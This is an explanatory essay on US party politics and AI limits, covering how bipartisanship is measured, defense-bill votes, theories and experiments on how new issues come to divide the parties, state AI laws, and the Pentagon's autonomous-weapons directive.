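# Whether AI safety commitments can stay bipartisan: autonomous weapons, surveillance and privacy in US party politics

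## What makes an issue bipartisan, and how is a party divide measured?

Democrats and Republicans make nearly all US law, and an issue is bipartisan when a majority, or at least a substantial share, of each party takes the same side. Large majorities of voters in both parties tell pollsters they want limits on military and surveillance uses of artificial intelligence (AI). Politicians are more divided. Democrats have written most of the bills that would impose such limits, and in 2026 a Republican administration turned against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or for fully autonomous weapons (weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action).

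Whether this makes AI limits a party-line issue depends on what one counts as partisan. People use the word for at least four things: one party's members sponsor a bill, the parties vote differently on it, their leaders talk about it differently, or their voters disagree. These often occur together, but they don't have to. On July 22, 2026, the House of Representatives split almost entirely along party lines over the yearly defense bill. Yet *House votes to adopt Department of War renaming as part of annual defense bill* (Freking, 2026) quoted Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, as wanting "to maintain the bipartisan nature of this bill", and the committee's Republican chairman, Mike Rogers, promised much the same.

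"AI safety commitment" here means the limits a company sets on how customers may use its models, the safety rules a developer adopts for building and releasing them, or a law that would make either binding. Members of Congress sponsor and vote on only the laws, so a party divide over a company's own limits and rules can appear only in what political leaders say and what voters tell pollsters.

### Sponsors, votes and laws

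A member of the House or Senate introduces a bill as its sponsor, and other members can join as cosponsors. The bill then goes to a committee, which can amend it, send it to the full chamber or take no action on it. In the Senate, ending debate, known as cloture, usually takes 60 of the 100 votes. Both chambers have to pass identical text before the bill goes to the president, who can sign or veto it.

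Members of Congress can sponsor almost any bill they like, but they can vote only on what reaches the floor, and the majority party's leaders mostly decide that. The political scientist Laurel Harbridge used this to explain why Congress looks more divided in its votes than in its cosponsorships. Harbridge's *Congress is more bipartisan than you think* (Good Authority, 2015) reports that 70% of recorded House votes in 2013 set a majority of Democrats against a majority of Republicans, up from less than 40% in 1973. Bipartisan cosponsorship fell by less than a fifth between 1973 and 2006, counting a bill as bipartisan if at least 20% of its cosponsors came from the party opposite the sponsor's. The bills that leaders brought to a vote changed more. Among cosponsored bills that got a roll call, the share with bipartisan coalitions dropped from 84% in the Congress that began in 1973 to 51% in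 the one that began in 1995. Harbridge's main analysis stops in the mid-2000s, and cosponsorship across party lines has declined somewhat since.

Enacted laws look more bipartisan than roll-call votes as a whole, which overrepresent the fights party leaders pick. In *Non-Party Government*, Curry and Lee examined votes on every law enacted from 1973 to 2016 and found the coalitions behind recent laws nearly as bipartisan as those of the 1970s. According to the Miller Center's *The Continuing Necessity for Bipartisanship*, majorities of both parties supported more than 80% of the laws enacted from 2012 to 2022. This is partly a selection effect. Different parties usually control Congress and the presidency, the Senate's 60-vote threshold stops most one-party bills, and narrow majorities lose members on hard questions, so the bills that pass are mostly ones both parties could accept.

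Cosponsorship also has measurement problems. Suppose a Democratic bill has ten cosponsors on the day it is introduced, one of them Republican. The Lugar Center's *The Bipartisan Index*, which ranks members of Congress by how often they work across party lines, counts the bill in its sponsor's favor because it requires only one cosponsor from the other party. The bill fails Harbridge's 20% test. Dobson and Lollis (2026), in *Congressional Bipartisanship Scores by Member and Issue Area, 1983–2024*, would score it 0.1, the other party's share of first-day cosponsors. A member's "attract" score is the average of this share over all their bills. A separate "offer" score is the fraction of the member's own first-day cosponsorships that went to the other party's bills. A member can score high on one and low on the other. Because scores based on only a few bills are noisy, Dobson and Lollis pull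 them toward the chamber's average. The same caution applies to any new issue with few bills.

Republicans held both chambers in 2025 and 2026, which affects how to interpret the Democratic authorship of AI limits. Minority members cosponsor the other party's bills more often than majority members do, because the majority proposes more of the legislation and chairs the committees. For this reason, the Lugar Center compares minority members only with past minority members. A Democratic bill without Republican cosponsors in a Republican Congress may reflect Republican opposition, or only the majority's ordinary reluctance to sign the minority's bills.

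### Measuring a divided vote

The simplest measure of the party divide on a roll call is the difference between the percentages of Democrats and Republicans who vote yes. If 200 of 210 Democrats and 60 of 215 Republicans vote for a bill, those percentages are 95% and 28%, a difference of 67 percentage points. If 120 of 210 Democrats and 110 of 215 Republicans vote for another bill, they are 57% and 51%, a difference of 6 points. Both bills pass, but the more divisive one gets 260 votes and the other gets 230, so the size of a win is a poor guide to whether both parties wanted the bill.

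The other common measure is the party-unity vote, a roll call on which a majority of one party opposes a majority of the other. Of the two examples, only the 67-point vote qualifies. But a few votes can change whether a roll call qualifies. If three of the 110 Republicans who voted yes in the 6-point example had voted no, 108 of the 215 Republicans would have been against. The roll call would then be a party-unity vote and count as much as the 67-point vote, even though the difference between the parties would be only about 7 points.

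The measure also depends heavily on what Congress votes on. Roll Call's *Vote studies* (2026) put party-unity votes at a record 85.3% of all roll calls in 2025, more than ten points above the previous high in 2023. The study cautions that nominations inflate the figure, since the Senate often votes twice on the same nominee, once to end debate and once to confirm. Such differences in what each chamber votes on can make their figures diverge widely. Brookings' *Party Unity Votes in Congress, 1953-2022* (2024) gives 2022 figures of 53.1% for the House and 83.1% for the Senate, and it is unlikely that senators disagreed with each other that much more than representatives did.

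A no vote is also ambiguous, because some members oppose a bill for going too far and others for not going far enough. UChicago News' *Roll-call votes may understate polarization in Congress, study finds* describes work by Anthony Fowler and Jeffrey Lewis on protest votes, in which members of the majority party oppose legislation they would otherwise support. Protest votes make up only about 1% to 3% of all votes, but they cause standard statistical models to place Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a prominent progressive, among the relatively moderate Democrats.

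### The defense bill as a test case

Congress passes much of the law on military AI as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets US defense policy. The NDAA authorizes spending, but a separate appropriations bill provides the money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), the House and Senate Armed Services Committees each hold hearings, then draft and amend their own version of the bill, a stage called markup. Each chamber debates its version, sometimes with hundreds of amendments. Negotiators from both chambers then agree on a single text, and each chamber holds a final vote on it. By fiscal 2025, Congress had enacted a defense authorization for 64 fiscal years in a row.

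That record is one reason the bill usually draws support from both parties. Members expect it to pass, so they attach other measures they want. The version negotiators produced in December 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has nine divisions, including a State Department authorization, a water projects act and a forestry act. The Senate's 60-vote threshold also encourages bipartisan support. In July 2026, as MeriTalk reported, Senate Democrats blocked debate on the 2027 bill when a cloture vote failed 50–46.

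The House's early versions of the defense bill have lately passed mostly along party lines. The House passed its own 2026 bill 231–196, with 17 Democrats in favor and 192 against (Fox News, *Trump to rename Defense Department as Department of War*), after Republicans had added amendments on transgender issues. The negotiated version passed 312–112 in December 2025. Republicans backed it 197–18 (Roll Call, *House votes overwhelmingly to pass compromise NDAA*, 2025), and 94 Democrats voted against it (Fox News, *House passes $901B military defense bill after Republican revolt collapses*), which leaves 115 in favor. The following July, the House passed its 2027 version 216–212, with only six Democrats in favor and seven Republicans opposed (Washington Examiner, *House passes $1.14 trillion defense policy bill amid Iran war*).

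| House vote | Democrats in favor | Republicans in favor | Difference | Party-unity vote? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented vote, divided | 95% | 28% | 67 points | Yes |
| Invented vote, close | 57% | 51% | 6 points | No |
| 2026 NDAA, House version | 8% | 98% | 90 points | Yes |
| 2026 NDAA, negotiated version | 55% | 92% | 37 points | No |
| 2027 NDAA, House version | 3% | 97% | 94 points | Yes |

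Essentially the same House voted twice on the 2026 bill within months, and the difference between the parties fell by 53 points from the first vote to the second. Members' views of national defense can hardly have changed that much in that time, but the bill's text had changed. Whether a vote is procedural also matters. Every Democrat voted against the motion that brought the negotiated bill to the floor, and then a majority of them voted for the bill.

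The House committee had already approved the 2027 bill 44–12, with support from all its Republicans and nearly half its Democrats. Mitchell and Timotija considered that unusually few Democrats (*House panel advances $1.15 trillion defense bill after marathon debate*). On the floor, Democrats objected to the spending level, the war with Iran and the conservative social provisions, and Republican leaders widened the split by attaching an elections bill. By December 8, the two parties' leaders on the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) were jointly releasing the negotiated text. None of the Democrats' objections concerned AI, so a 94-point difference on a package like this is very weak evidence about any single AI provision. Votes on individual amendments are much better evidence where they exist.

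### Gaps, sorting and salience among voters

The usual measure of a party divide among voters is the party gap, the difference in percentage points between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who support something. It should always be reported with the two shares, because the same gap can appear whether or not majorities of both parties agree. If 85% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans favor a rule, the gap is 15 points and most voters in both parties favor the rule. If the shares are 58% and 43%, the gap is still 15 points, but most Democrats favor the rule and most Republicans do not.

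A growing gap between the parties can come from polarization or sorting, which are easy to confuse. Polarization is a widening distance between the positions of two groups, here the two parties. Sorting happens when people's views come to line up with their party, whether or not those views become more extreme. The political scientist Morris Fiorina uses "polarization" more narrowly, to mean that the public as a whole moves away from the middle. He illustrates the difference between polarization and sorting with hypothetical electorates in *The Political Parties Have Sorted*. The table below uses his numbers and adds the party gap on a policy that every liberal supports and every conservative opposes.

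| Electorate | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 70 liberals, 30 conservatives | 100 moderates | 30 liberals, 70 conservatives | 40 points |
| The middle vanishes, no sorting | 105 liberals, 45 conservatives | None | 45 liberals, 105 conservatives | 40 points |
| Sorting, the middle stays | 100 liberals | 100 moderates | 100 conservatives | 100 points |
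| Both | 150 liberals | None | 150 conservatives | 100 points |

The gap stays the same when the moderates disappear, and it reaches its maximum when people change parties without changing their views. A widening party gap on AI would therefore be good evidence of sorting but poor evidence that Americans had become more extreme about AI.

Fiorina thinks most of the change in the American public since the 1970s has been sorting. Levendusky's *The Partisan Sort* similarly finds that voters responded to the parties' drift apart mostly without becoming more extreme. Government Executive's *What If the Pundits Are Right After All?* (2013), a reply to Fiorina, argues that sorting and polarization are two aspects of one phenomenon, since Americans became more polarized as they sorted. The disagreement matters less for a single policy question, because a party gap has the same political effect whichever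 process produced it.

An issue can also split the country deeply without splitting the parties. *Once More Unto the Breach* (Fiorina, 2024) gives the Vietnam War as an example. In the late 1960s, the Democratic Party contained both the antiwar protesters and many of the police and construction workers who fought them in the streets. Even on issues that do divide the parties, ordinary voters are less sorted by party than officials are. About a quarter of Republicans say abortion should always be a woman's choice, and a similar share of Democrats oppose stronger gun laws, though their own parties' leaders now rarely hold these views. Politicians could therefore divide over AI limits that both parties' voters support.

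How long they can keep doing this depends partly on salience, meaning how much an issue matters to people when they vote, donate or call a congressional office. Someone can favor a ban on fully autonomous weapons and never choose a candidate because of it. Harbridge notes that most members represent districts that already lean toward their party, and that they rarely lose a seat for disagreeing with constituents on a given bill. If few people base their vote on an issue, even large poll majorities in both parties put little pressure on such members.

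## How does a new issue come to divide the parties?

Most explanations of party division start with politicians, because a new issue usually reaches Congress before many voters have an opinion about it. The explanations differ on why politicians take opposite sides and how voters follow them, and therefore on how easily anyone could reverse a division over AI.

### Party cues, issue evolution and sorting

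A party cue is a signal from a party's leaders that shows supporters which side of an issue their party takes. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller gave an influential account of how cues work. Leaders' messages reach the public mostly through the news, so people who follow politics closely receive more of them. People tend to accept the messages that fit their party and values. When a pollster asks for an opinion, they base their answer on whichever accepted messages come to mind.

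Two predictions follow, both summarized in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. If leaders of both parties agree, support for their position rises with people's political knowledge (the "mainstream effect"). If leaders disagree, the best-informed Democrats and Republicans move furthest apart (the "polarization effect"). *Understanding Public Opinion in Debates over Biomedical Research*, which discusses embryonic stem cells, describes the second pattern, saying that college-educated Democrats and Republicans tend to differ more than less educated ones do when party leaders openly disagree.

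Cues can change opinion quickly. In 1971, with inflation near 7%, President Richard Nixon announced wage and price controls, a major departure from his administration's policy. Zaller (1992) recounts in *The mainstream and polarization effects* that commentators across the political spectrum praised the decision. Support for controls jumped from 37% to 82% among Republican activists, and rose by about 10 percentage points among the whole public over the following weeks. A party divide that rested only on cues could therefore shrink fast, at least among activists, if a leader changed sides. In the later *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller keeps the core of his theory but argues that his 1992 book understated the force of opinions that leaders cannot easily shape.

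In *On the Structure and Sequence of Issue Evolution*, Carmines and Stimson (1986) describe a slower process, which they call issue evolution. Their main case is racial desegregation, which the parties rarely fought over for much of the twentieth century, until they began offering opposing policies in 1964. In their account, politicians in Congress changed their behavior first, then voters came to see the parties as differing on race, and afterward voters' feelings about the parties changed. A division that has gone through all these stages is much harder to reverse than one that follows a single speech, because voters now see the issue as part of each party's identity.

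Sorting is the voters' part of this sequence, and they can do it by changing their views or changing parties. Levendusky's *On-Line Appendix for The Partisan Sort* (2009) draws on repeated interviews with the same people. Among those whose party and ideology came into line between 1994 and 1996, 75% changed how liberal or conservative they called themselves, 9% changed party, and 16% changed both. The appendix also reports a correlation of 0.89 between the distance separating the parties in the House and the share of the public who saw important differences between the parties. This is weaker evidence than the interviews, which show individuals changing their minds, because any two trends that rise over the same decades will correlate strongly.

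Voters adopt their party's position more readily on some issues than on others. Levendusky looked at people who disagreed with their party's leaders on an issue in 1992 and checked their views again in 1994. On government services and spending, 35% had moved toward their party's position without changing parties. On abortion, the most common result was no change. Less than 1% of respondents had no opinion on abortion in 1992, compared with 10% on defense spending. Similarly, 71% of Democrats took the most conservative position available on school busing in the 1970s, although the party's platform supported busing. Many prominent Democrats, particularly in the South, also opposed busing, so Democratic voters were getting mixed signals.

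This suggests that cues should matter most on issues where people have no firm opinion and their party's leaders are united. If voters came to care about AI surveillance the way they care about abortion, leaders would find it harder to change their minds. The parties' positions also change after they form. Jochim (2012), in *The Making of Partisan Issues*, followed 18 issues in Congress from 1975 to 2004 and found that the level of partisanship on each issue varied over time.

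### Presidents, allied groups and issue ownership

Politicians can also divide over things they mostly agree about. In *Beyond Ideology*, the political scientist Frances Lee argues that many party fights in the Senate come from competition for power, not disagreement about what government should do. This competition centers on the president, whose legislative success helps the president's party but does little for the other party and may hurt it. Senators in both parties therefore have a reason to care whether the president succeeds, whatever they think of the policy.

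In *Dividers, not uniters* (2008), Lee used Senate votes from 1981 to 2004 to test whether the parties divide more on issues the president champions. Because presidents may champion issues that already divide the parties, Lee controlled for each vote's subject and analyzed ideologically divisive issues separately. The parties were still consistently further apart on items from the president's agenda. The effect could be stronger now. President Donald Trump achieved much more in Congress in 2025 than in 2017, despite similar approval ratings and a similar share of seats for his party. In *Political Leverage and Legislative Strategy* (2026), Lee points to Trump's greater leverage over congressional Republicans.

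On this account, a division could fade when the president loses interest or leaves office, provided voters haven't sorted along party lines by then. But Lee's evidence comes from votes on presidents' legislative agendas, so it applies less directly to a president's quarrel with a company, such as the 2026 quarrel with Anthropic.

Interest groups are another possible source of division. In *A Theory of Political Parties*, Bawn, Cohen and colleagues (2011) describe parties as coalitions of groups that want particular policies and exert most of their influence when parties choose candidates. Voters know little about politics, so parties can often serve these groups without losing elections. If this is right, the parties could divide over AI when their allied groups do, even if most voters in both parties agree. The division would then last as long as those alliances.

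A new issue can also divide the parties when it is linked to an older issue that already divides them. The public tends to trust one party more than the other on a given subject, a pattern called issue ownership. When advocates present a technology as a problem of racial justice or policing, politicians can apply their party's existing position on that subject to the technology. The evidence for this in AI policy comes mostly from state legislatures.

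### Experiments on labels, early movers and arguments

Historical cases can't show how much of an opinion comes from the party and how much from the policy, because people usually learn both at once. The psychologist Geoffrey Cohen separated them in *Party Over Policy* (2003). In the first of four studies, he showed 48 strongly liberal and 31 strongly conservative students an invented newspaper report about a state welfare plan. Some read about a generous plan, with almost $800 a month for a family with one child, full medical insurance and two years of college tuition. Others read about a plan that paid $250 a month, with few other benefits. Each report also stated either that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported the plan, or the reverse.

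On a scale from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favor), liberal students gave the plan an average of 5.46 when Democrats supported it and 3.15 when Democrats opposed it. Conservative students gave it 5.49 with Republican support and 2.69 without. For both groups, the party's position affected ratings more than whether the plan was generous or harsh. When asked what had influenced them, the students rated the plan's details at 5.71 out of 7 and the beliefs of the typical Democrat or Republican at only 3.25.

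Each party was also more persuasive when it took an unexpected position. For example, when Republicans backed the generous plan, both liberal and conservative students preferred it to the harsh one. Cohen had not predicted this effect, so it is less certain than the main result. If it holds more generally, Republican sponsors could win more support for a limit on military AI than the same number of Democratic sponsors.

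Cohen's experiment may exaggerate the power of party labels. The students were unusually committed partisans, and the reports they read quoted politicians justifying each side, so they received arguments along with the labels. Cohen also expects labels to matter less when a policy's merits are clear or when the party has no obvious connection to the subject.

Later research supports both the effect of party cues and its limits. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking* describes work by Hill and Huber in which people who learned how the parties had voted in Congress moved toward their own party's position. News of a party-line vote can therefore divide voters who had no strong view before. According to NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026), Ryan McKay and a colleague found that clear information about a policy weakened the effect of party cues, but encouraging people to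 think harder made no measurable difference.

An unfamiliar technology such as solar geoengineering is a closer comparison with AI. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* tested messages about reflecting sunlight to cool the planet. The party a message came from affected people's perceptions more than how the message framed the technology. Policy preferences changed little. A Democratic source raised Democrats' support for combining geoengineering with emissions cuts from 62% to 65%, and Republicans' preferences stayed about the same.

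These experiments take each party's side as given. *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (Macy, Deri and colleagues, 2019) reports two online experiments that tested whether chance could decide which side each party takes. The 4,581 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, responded to 20 statements on unfamiliar subjects, such as robot lawyers and a ban on cryptocurrencies. Each experiment randomly divided its participants among ten separate groups, or "worlds". In two worlds, people answered without knowing what anyone else thought. In the other eight, they saw which party had so far been more likely to agree with each statement, and their answers updated what the next person in that world saw.

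In the first experiment, seeing the party information raised the average party gap from about 10 points to 29 among people who identified strongly with a party, and from 8 to 21 among the rest. But on 13 of the 20 statements, Democrats were more supportive than Republicans in some worlds and less supportive in others. For example, Democrats favored a statement about genetic information and Republicans opposed it in two worlds, while the sides were reversed in two others. The gap among the first ten people to answer predicted the gap among everyone after them (correlation 0.67) much better than the gap in the worlds without party information did (0.18).

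In the second experiment, participants could win a $100 prize for predicting which party would agree, and were asked to pick an explanation for their party's position before giving their own opinion. This seems to have drawn their attention to the statements' content. The first ten answers mattered less (0.42), and the leanings people showed without party information mattered more (0.69).

A party divide can therefore begin more or less by accident, but only where existing opinions are weak. Macy and colleagues chose statements with little partisan content, and they accept that religious and ideological commitments shape views on subjects like reproductive rights. Their design also made early leads hard to overturn, because participants saw which party was ahead but not by how much. A small AI bill with no obvious partisan content fits these conditions better than a limit on weapons does,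 since the parties already disagree about defense.

Messages can still persuade people who know that their party's leader disagrees. In *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) tested 48 messages on 24 policy issues. Some participants had learned that their own party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite side, and others had not. The leader's position changed people's opinions, as MIT Sloan's *Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought* (2023) notes, but the messages were no less persuasive to people who had learned it.

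Suppose an argument raises Republican support for a rule from 50% to 55%, and learning of Trump's opposition lowers support by 10 points. If the two effects add up, Republicans who receive both will support the rule at 45%, compared with 40% for those who learn only of Trump's opposition. The argument adds five points with or without the cue, but it offsets only half of the cue's effect. In *Have we become too partisan to be swayed*, Rand describes cues and arguments as separate pieces of evidence that people combine.

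Brailey and Kelly reproduced the results in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)* and found that they held up under further checks. The original study covered many more issues than Cohen's, which tested a single welfare plan, so it is the better guide to how voters respond to arguments in general. But its participants saw a leader's position without the talking points that partisan media would normally add, so a real campaign may be harder to argue against. The messenger can matter too. In *Endorsements vs. information*, a set of experiments during COVID-19, Trump's endorsement of vaccination polarized responses, while expert guidance rarely did.

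### How state legislators divided over AI

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, have made the most detailed study of this process in AI policy. They combined a survey of state legislators with case studies of AI laws passed between 2019 and 2022, and they propose four "partisan triggers" that can turn a new issue into a party fight:

- **Problem definition:** what advocates say is wrong. Lawmakers may react differently to a complaint that software is secret than to a complaint that it is racist.
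- **Policy tool:** what the law would do. Requiring a company to notify people is a much lighter burden than banning a product.
- **Stakeholders:** who supports or opposes the bill, such as businesses, civil rights groups or academics.
- **Policy area:** which existing field the bill belongs to. Criminal justice and insurance, for example, each have their own interest groups and old arguments.

Political scientists call such a field a policy subsystem. AI touches many of them, so advocates can often choose where to place a bill, which Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping". It resembles the better-known practice of venue shopping, except that advocates look for the most favorable subject rather than the most favorable institution, such as a court or a committee. For example, supporters of a limit on government AI could present it as a matter of policing or of how the state uses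 technology.

From late 2021 to early 2022, Jacobson and colleagues emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators. They received answers from 129 offices in 44 states, and about 65% of those offices were Republican. Most respondents of both parties wanted to begin regulating AI immediately, and 96% said AI needed careful management. The parties differed much more on some uses of AI than on others.

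| Legislators' view | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% | 6 points |
| Support data privacy legislation | 70% | 61% | 9 points |
| Prefer formal government regulation of AI | 67% | 38% | 29 points |
| Risks outweigh benefits: self-driving cars | 28% | 31% | 3 points |
| Risks outweigh benefits: personalized recommendations | 53% | 48% | 5 points |
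| Risks outweigh benefits: automating labor | 30% | 18% | 12 points |
| Risks outweigh benefits: police use | 51% | 18% | 33 points |
| Risks outweigh benefits: autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% | 36 points |

The widest gaps were on weapons and policing, subjects that already divided the parties. This fits the idea that AI takes on the existing party divisions of each field where it is used. But the sample had only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so sampling error alone could produce gaps of up to about 17 points. The gaps on weapons, police use and formal regulation are well above that, but the others in the table could be due to chance.

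The weapons question also did not measure whether legislators wanted limits. Respondents could say that the benefits outweighed the risks but that autonomous weapons still needed "careful management and/or regulation". A Republican who chose that answer is among the 71% who did not think the risks outweighed the benefits, but might well vote for a rule requiring human control. The 36-point gap is good evidence that the parties' legislators saw the technology differently, but much weaker evidence that they would disagree about a particular restriction.

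Attitudes toward regulation in general were less partisan. Jacobson and colleagues looked for patterns across 12 of the questions. The main pattern, which accounted for 54% of the variation, set innovation against ethics and regulation and had little to do with party. A second pattern, which accounted for 21%, did follow party lines.

The case studies show what happened when legislators had to vote. Jacobson and colleagues describe how the parties voted without giving tallies.

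| Law | Main requirement | How the parties voted |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho HB 118 (2019) | Public access to documents on pretrial risk software | Unanimous |
| Illinois HB 2557 (2019) | Notice and consent before AI reviews a job applicant's video interview | Bipartisan support |
| Illinois HB 53 (2021) | Reporting of applicants' race and ethnicity by some employers that use AI | A small group of Republicans opposed |
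| Colorado SB 169 (2021) | Insurers' own testing and reporting for discrimination | Party line |
| Colorado SB 113 (2022) | Pause on new facial recognition purchases by police and schools, plus interim rules | Republicans split |

Idaho's law concerned software that helps judges decide which defendants to release before trial. The sponsor, Republican Greg Chaney, first wanted proof that such tools were free of bias, and supporters told a House committee that the software could discriminate by race. Some legislators denied that it did. A representative of the state's criminal defense lawyers called the danger theoretical and argued that the existing bail system was already unfair because it favored people with money.

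Chaney and the other supporters then argued instead that the public should be able to see how the software weighed each factor, which they said nobody outside the companies could do. The committee narrowly approved the bill, and Chaney offered to work on amendments. The final version dropped the requirement to prove that the tools were unbiased but kept public access to the documents, with no exception for trade secrets. The legislature, dominated by Republicans, passed it unanimously.

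The less partisan description of the problem was one of several things that could explain the bill's success. Removing the bias test, which had raised doubts about how anyone would carry it out, made the law less demanding. The bill also had a powerful ally in the American Bail Coalition, whose director helped draft and amend it. The coalition represents bail insurers, and risk software threatened their business because defendants whom judges release without bail don't need them. The American Civil Liberties Union also persuaded some skeptics by testifying about a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the public health insurance program. Those skeptics began to see the bill as a limit on government technology in general. The case therefore supports all four triggers, but we can't tell from it which mattered most.

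Illinois provides a cleaner comparison, because the same legislature acted twice on AI in hiring. The 2019 law required only notice and consent, and business groups registered their support. In 2021, lawmakers added a reporting requirement on race and ethnicity for employers that relied entirely on AI to choose whom to interview. Some Republicans objected to the burden on small businesses, but another, Representative Wheeler, defended the requirement as modest. Only a small group voted no, so the bill was still bipartisan by any usual measure. The comparison suggests that stronger requirements and an emphasis on race lost the bill some Republican votes, but far from all of them.

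Colorado's insurance bill had no such support among Republicans. It concerned discrimination, and the witnesses represented groups that had fought over regulation for years. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed the bill or asked for major changes. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice organizations supported it, and no academics testified. The bill only required insurers to test their own systems and report the results, with no enforcement, but Democrats still had to pass it over Republican opposition.

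The facial recognition bill a year later was tougher, barring police and schools from acquiring new systems, yet some of the most vocal opponents of the insurance bill voted for it. Racial discrimination was now one concern among several. All six academics who testified supported the bill. The only two witnesses who opposed it were a security industry association and Clearview AI, a facial recognition company with little lobbying experience. The systems' users did not unite against the bill either. A representative of the state's police chiefs supported a pause until there were rules, while the director of an information-sharing consortium argued that the tools could improve public safety. The bill also restricted what government could do, which may appeal to Republicans who distrust rules for private business.

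In Colorado, then, the stricter bill was the less partisan one, so a law's strictness can't by itself explain when Republicans object. Who had to obey the law and whether organized businesses opposed it seem to have mattered more. This suggests that whether limits on military AI become partisan may depend on how defense contractors and the armed forces respond, as well as on how strict the limits are.

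Jacobson and colleagues doubt that early agreement on mild rules will last. A Republican may support a notice requirement because it heads off stronger rules and implicitly permits the use of AI, while a Democrat may support the same requirement as a first step toward stronger rules. They call this "pseudo-consensus". Agreement would then end when someone proposed the next step, as it began to do in Illinois.

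Only about 2% of the legislators responded to the study's survey, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI. The study's cases include only enacted laws, so they cannot show how party conflict kills bills, and they exclude laws on data privacy and autonomous vehicles. All of the evidence predates 2023 and much of AI companies' present lobbying operation. Jacobson and colleagues believe that the opportunity for bipartisan laws has narrowed since then, but they can't test this with their data. State legislators do not vote on the Pentagon's budget, so the respondents had little occasion to act on the opinions they gave about autonomous weapons.

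### Signs that distinguish the causes

A party-line vote on AI is compatible with almost all of these explanations, and it may not need one specific to AI. In 2025, the record year for party-unity votes, 29 House Republicans and 14 Republican senators sided with their party on every such vote, according to Roll Call's *2025 sets new mark for partisanship on Capitol Hill* (2026). An AI vote that looks like the rest of the year's votes is therefore weak evidence about the politics of AI in particular.

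Timing and comparisons are more useful for identifying the cause. The checklist below gives the evidence that would support or count against each possible cause. Several causes can operate at once, and one can lead to another. For example, a president's stand can become a cue that eventually leads voters to bring their party and their views on the issue into line.

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
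|---|---|---|
| Ordinary party conflict | The parties divide over a whole package or a procedural motion but agree on the AI provision alone | The AI provision divides them in a separate vote |
| Existing disagreement about policy | Voters or legislators differ before leaders take sides, and in polls that name no politician | The gap appears only when a poll names a party or politician |
| Party cues | The gap opens soon after leaders take sides and is widest among people who follow politics closely | The gap was just as wide beforehand, or is no wider among attentive people |
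| Issue evolution and sorting | Congress divides first, voters then notice, and over several years they change their views to match their party | Voters divide before Congress does, or can't say where the parties stand |
| Presidential leadership | Similar proposals draw more party-line votes after the president takes a side | The parties vote the same way before and after |
| Issue ownership and policy area | The same restriction divides the parties when it concerns policing or race, but not when it concerns transparency | The parties divide equally whatever the subject |
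| Policy tool | The parties agree on notices and reports but divide over bans and penalties | They divide over mild measures too, or agree on strict ones |
| Interest groups | Votes follow the positions of groups allied with each party, and a party splits when its allies do | The parties divide although their allies agree or take no position |

Presidential leadership will usually be the hardest of these to isolate, since presidents often choose issues on which the parties already disagree. The best evidence would be two votes on nearly identical text, one before the president took a position and one after. If there has been only one vote, the next best option is to compare the cosponsors of similar bills introduced before and after the president took a position, as long as the same party held the majority throughout.

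## How did limits on autonomous weapons become a dispute between the parties?

For more than a decade, Democrats and Republicans had little reason to fight over autonomous weapons, because the rules both parties accepted banned almost none of them. The fight in 2026 started over an AI company's terms for selling its software to the Pentagon, and it became openly partisan in the last week of February.

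### What both parties accepted before 2026

The main policy was Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's internal rules on autonomy in weapons. Ashton Carter, deputy defense secretary under President Barack Obama, issued it in November 2012. The first Trump administration made few changes to it. A note in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) describes the May 2017 changes as administrative updates to titles and references. The Biden administration reissued the directive in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the new version, told reporters it was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense.

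The directive classifies weapons by what the operator does. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only a target, or a specific group of targets, that its operator has chosen. An operator-supervised weapon picks and engages its own targets while a person watches and can stop it. A fully autonomous weapon picks and engages its own targets without supervision. People often describe these arrangements as having a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop.

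Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the military fields them. This review doesn't apply to semi-autonomous weapons, or to supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting at incoming missiles and other objects. The deputy defense secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

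Every weapon the directive covers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" was deliberately left without an agreed definition. A 2018 US government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, called it a flexible term because the right level of judgment differs between weapons and situations. A commander can exercise this judgment without manual control, by deciding where, when and why to release a weapon that then finds its targets alone. The Congressional Research Service adds that, contrary to many news reports, US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons.

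Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) illustrates how unclear the categories can be. A brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of enemy tanks, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that a human selected. The same drone can also belong to different categories depending on how the military uses it. Anduril's Altius can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to strike. A contract that rules out "fully autonomous weapons" may therefore restrict how the military uses weapons more than how companies build them.

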